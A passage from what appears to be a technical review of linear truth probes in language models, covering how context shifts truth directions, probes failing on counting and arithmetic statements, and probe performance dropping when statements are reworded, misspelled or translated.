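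The stretching is milder. In the final layer, the average ratio of squared lengths ranges from 0.85 to 1.34 across models and datasets, or roughly 8% shorter to 16% longer in vector length. In the middle layers, the ratio almost always peaks above 1. The two larger models distinguish relevant from random text mainly by the angle, and the two smaller ones mainly by the length.

However, neither measure depends on which statements are true. Let $s$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The truth vector is then

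$$v = s\,(a_{\text{support}} - a_{\text{refute}}),$$

both with and without context. The factor $s$ appears in both vectors and cancels in the angle and the length ratio, so reversing every truth label would change nothing. What rotates could be the model's representation of the instruction to support or refute the claim. Adarsh and colleagues do report that difference-of-means probes classify truth reasonably well from these activations, so truth is present in them, but the angles do not isolate it. They also kept only the statements for which the model followed all four prompts. For one dataset with Llama, it followed the prompts with context only 41% of the time.

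A more direct test is to fit a probe on sentences without context, then measure how adding context changes its scores. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) ran this kind of test with three probing methods in four models. Sentences moved along the probes' directions when the context supported or contradicted them, as they should, but irrelevant context also moved them considerably. Shifting a premise along a direction showed that its position partly determines the position of a related conclusion, which suggests that the models use these directions when they combine statements.

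### When the model has to count

Probes fail most clearly on counting. In the experiments of Poulis and colleagues, a probe trained and tested on F3 has an AUROC of about 1.0, compared with about 0.75 for one trained and tested on F4. When they varied the length of the list, the AUROC dropped as soon as there were three cities and fell little further at four or five. A probe trained on F3, the easier version, has an AUROC of only about 0.6 on F4. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two operations gets about 0.65 on three. The limit on counting appears in all four models and under every prompt.

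One explanation is that the model fails to work out the truth. If it counts wrongly, its activations cannot contain the right verdict, and no probe that merely reads its verdict will find one. The figure of 0.75 fits this account. Suppose the activations store a definite yes-or-no verdict that is right with probability $a$, for true and false statements alike. A probe that reads the verdict perfectly then has an AUROC of

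$$a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2a(1-a) = a,$$

where the second term counts ties as half. A model that is right about 75% of the counting statements would thus produce the observed score even if it encoded its verdicts in a perfectly linear way.

The other explanation is that the model has the information, but no flat boundary separates true statements from false ones. For example, it might store the actual number of German cities along one direction and the number given in the statement along another. True statements would then sit at points such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), and false ones at (1, 2) and (2, 1). This is the same arrangement as in the background section, where no straight line can separate the two groups.

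Poulis and colleagues did not measure how often the models answer these questions correctly, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. If Llama 3.1 8B answers F4 questions correctly 95% of the time and a linear probe at every layer still scores 0.75, the problem is in the encoding or the choice of token. If the model's accuracy is also about 75%, researchers could refit the probe to the model's own answers. A score near 1 would then mean that the model represents its answer linearly but counts badly.

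There is some evidence for an encoding problem in longer reasoning. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) looks for a signal, before the answer appears, of whether a chain of reasoning will reach the right answer. The signal is strong but mixed up with the kind of step the model is taking, such as making a plan or retrieving a fact. The paper suggests that the boundary is probably piecewise linear, with a different flat piece for each kind of step. A probe fitted to all the steps together would miss much of this structure. But the label there is whether the reasoning eventually succeeds, which is further from the truth of a statement than a count of cities is.

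### Rewording the same facts

The final challenge changes how the statements are written while keeping the facts the same. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (October 2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, reordered words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They trained and tested each probe on the altered statements, which most transfer studies don't do, so a drop in performance can't come from a probe that learned the wrong features of the original wording.

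On Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 before the text was altered. Their AUROCs fell as the altered text became less predictable to the model, which Haller and colleagues measured by perplexity. The activation probes were a linear probe and a small neural network, and the slope of AUROC against perplexity was −0.43 for one and −0.46 for the other. Translation lowered AUROC more than the perplexity of the translated text would suggest.

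For the neural network probe, slopes on the same statements range from −0.07 in Gemma 3 4B to −1.53 in Llama 3.1 70B, which would make the largest model the most fragile. These comparisons need care because the paper describes the slopes as standardised, yet one reported value is −5.30, and a fully standardised slope with a single predictor can't go below −1. A flat slope can also mean that a probe never worked. The linear probe has a slope of 0.00 for Gemma 3 4B on all four datasets, and Haller and colleagues excluded Llama 3.2 1B from their comparison of model sizes because its starting AUROC was only 0.59.

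Negation was the exception and did not reduce the performance of either activation probe, presumably because the probes could learn the axis for negated statements directly, as the two-axis account predicts.

Haller and colleagues also asked the models whether each statement was correct and used the probability of the reply as a score. In Llama 3.1 8B, this score fell faster than the probes' performance, with a slope of −0.64. At least some of the probes' loss may therefore come from the model's trouble understanding the altered text, rather than from a change in how it encodes truth. Restricting the test to exam questions that the model had answered correctly did not flatten the slopes, but the model had answered them in their original wording and may still have had trouble with the altered versions.

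Their choice of layer may explain another part of the loss. They picked the best of up to six layers using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If the model needs more layers to process a garbled or translated sentence, as it seems to for counting and arithmetic, the sentence's truth value might become readable only after the layer they probed. Choosing the layer separately for each kind of alteration would test this.
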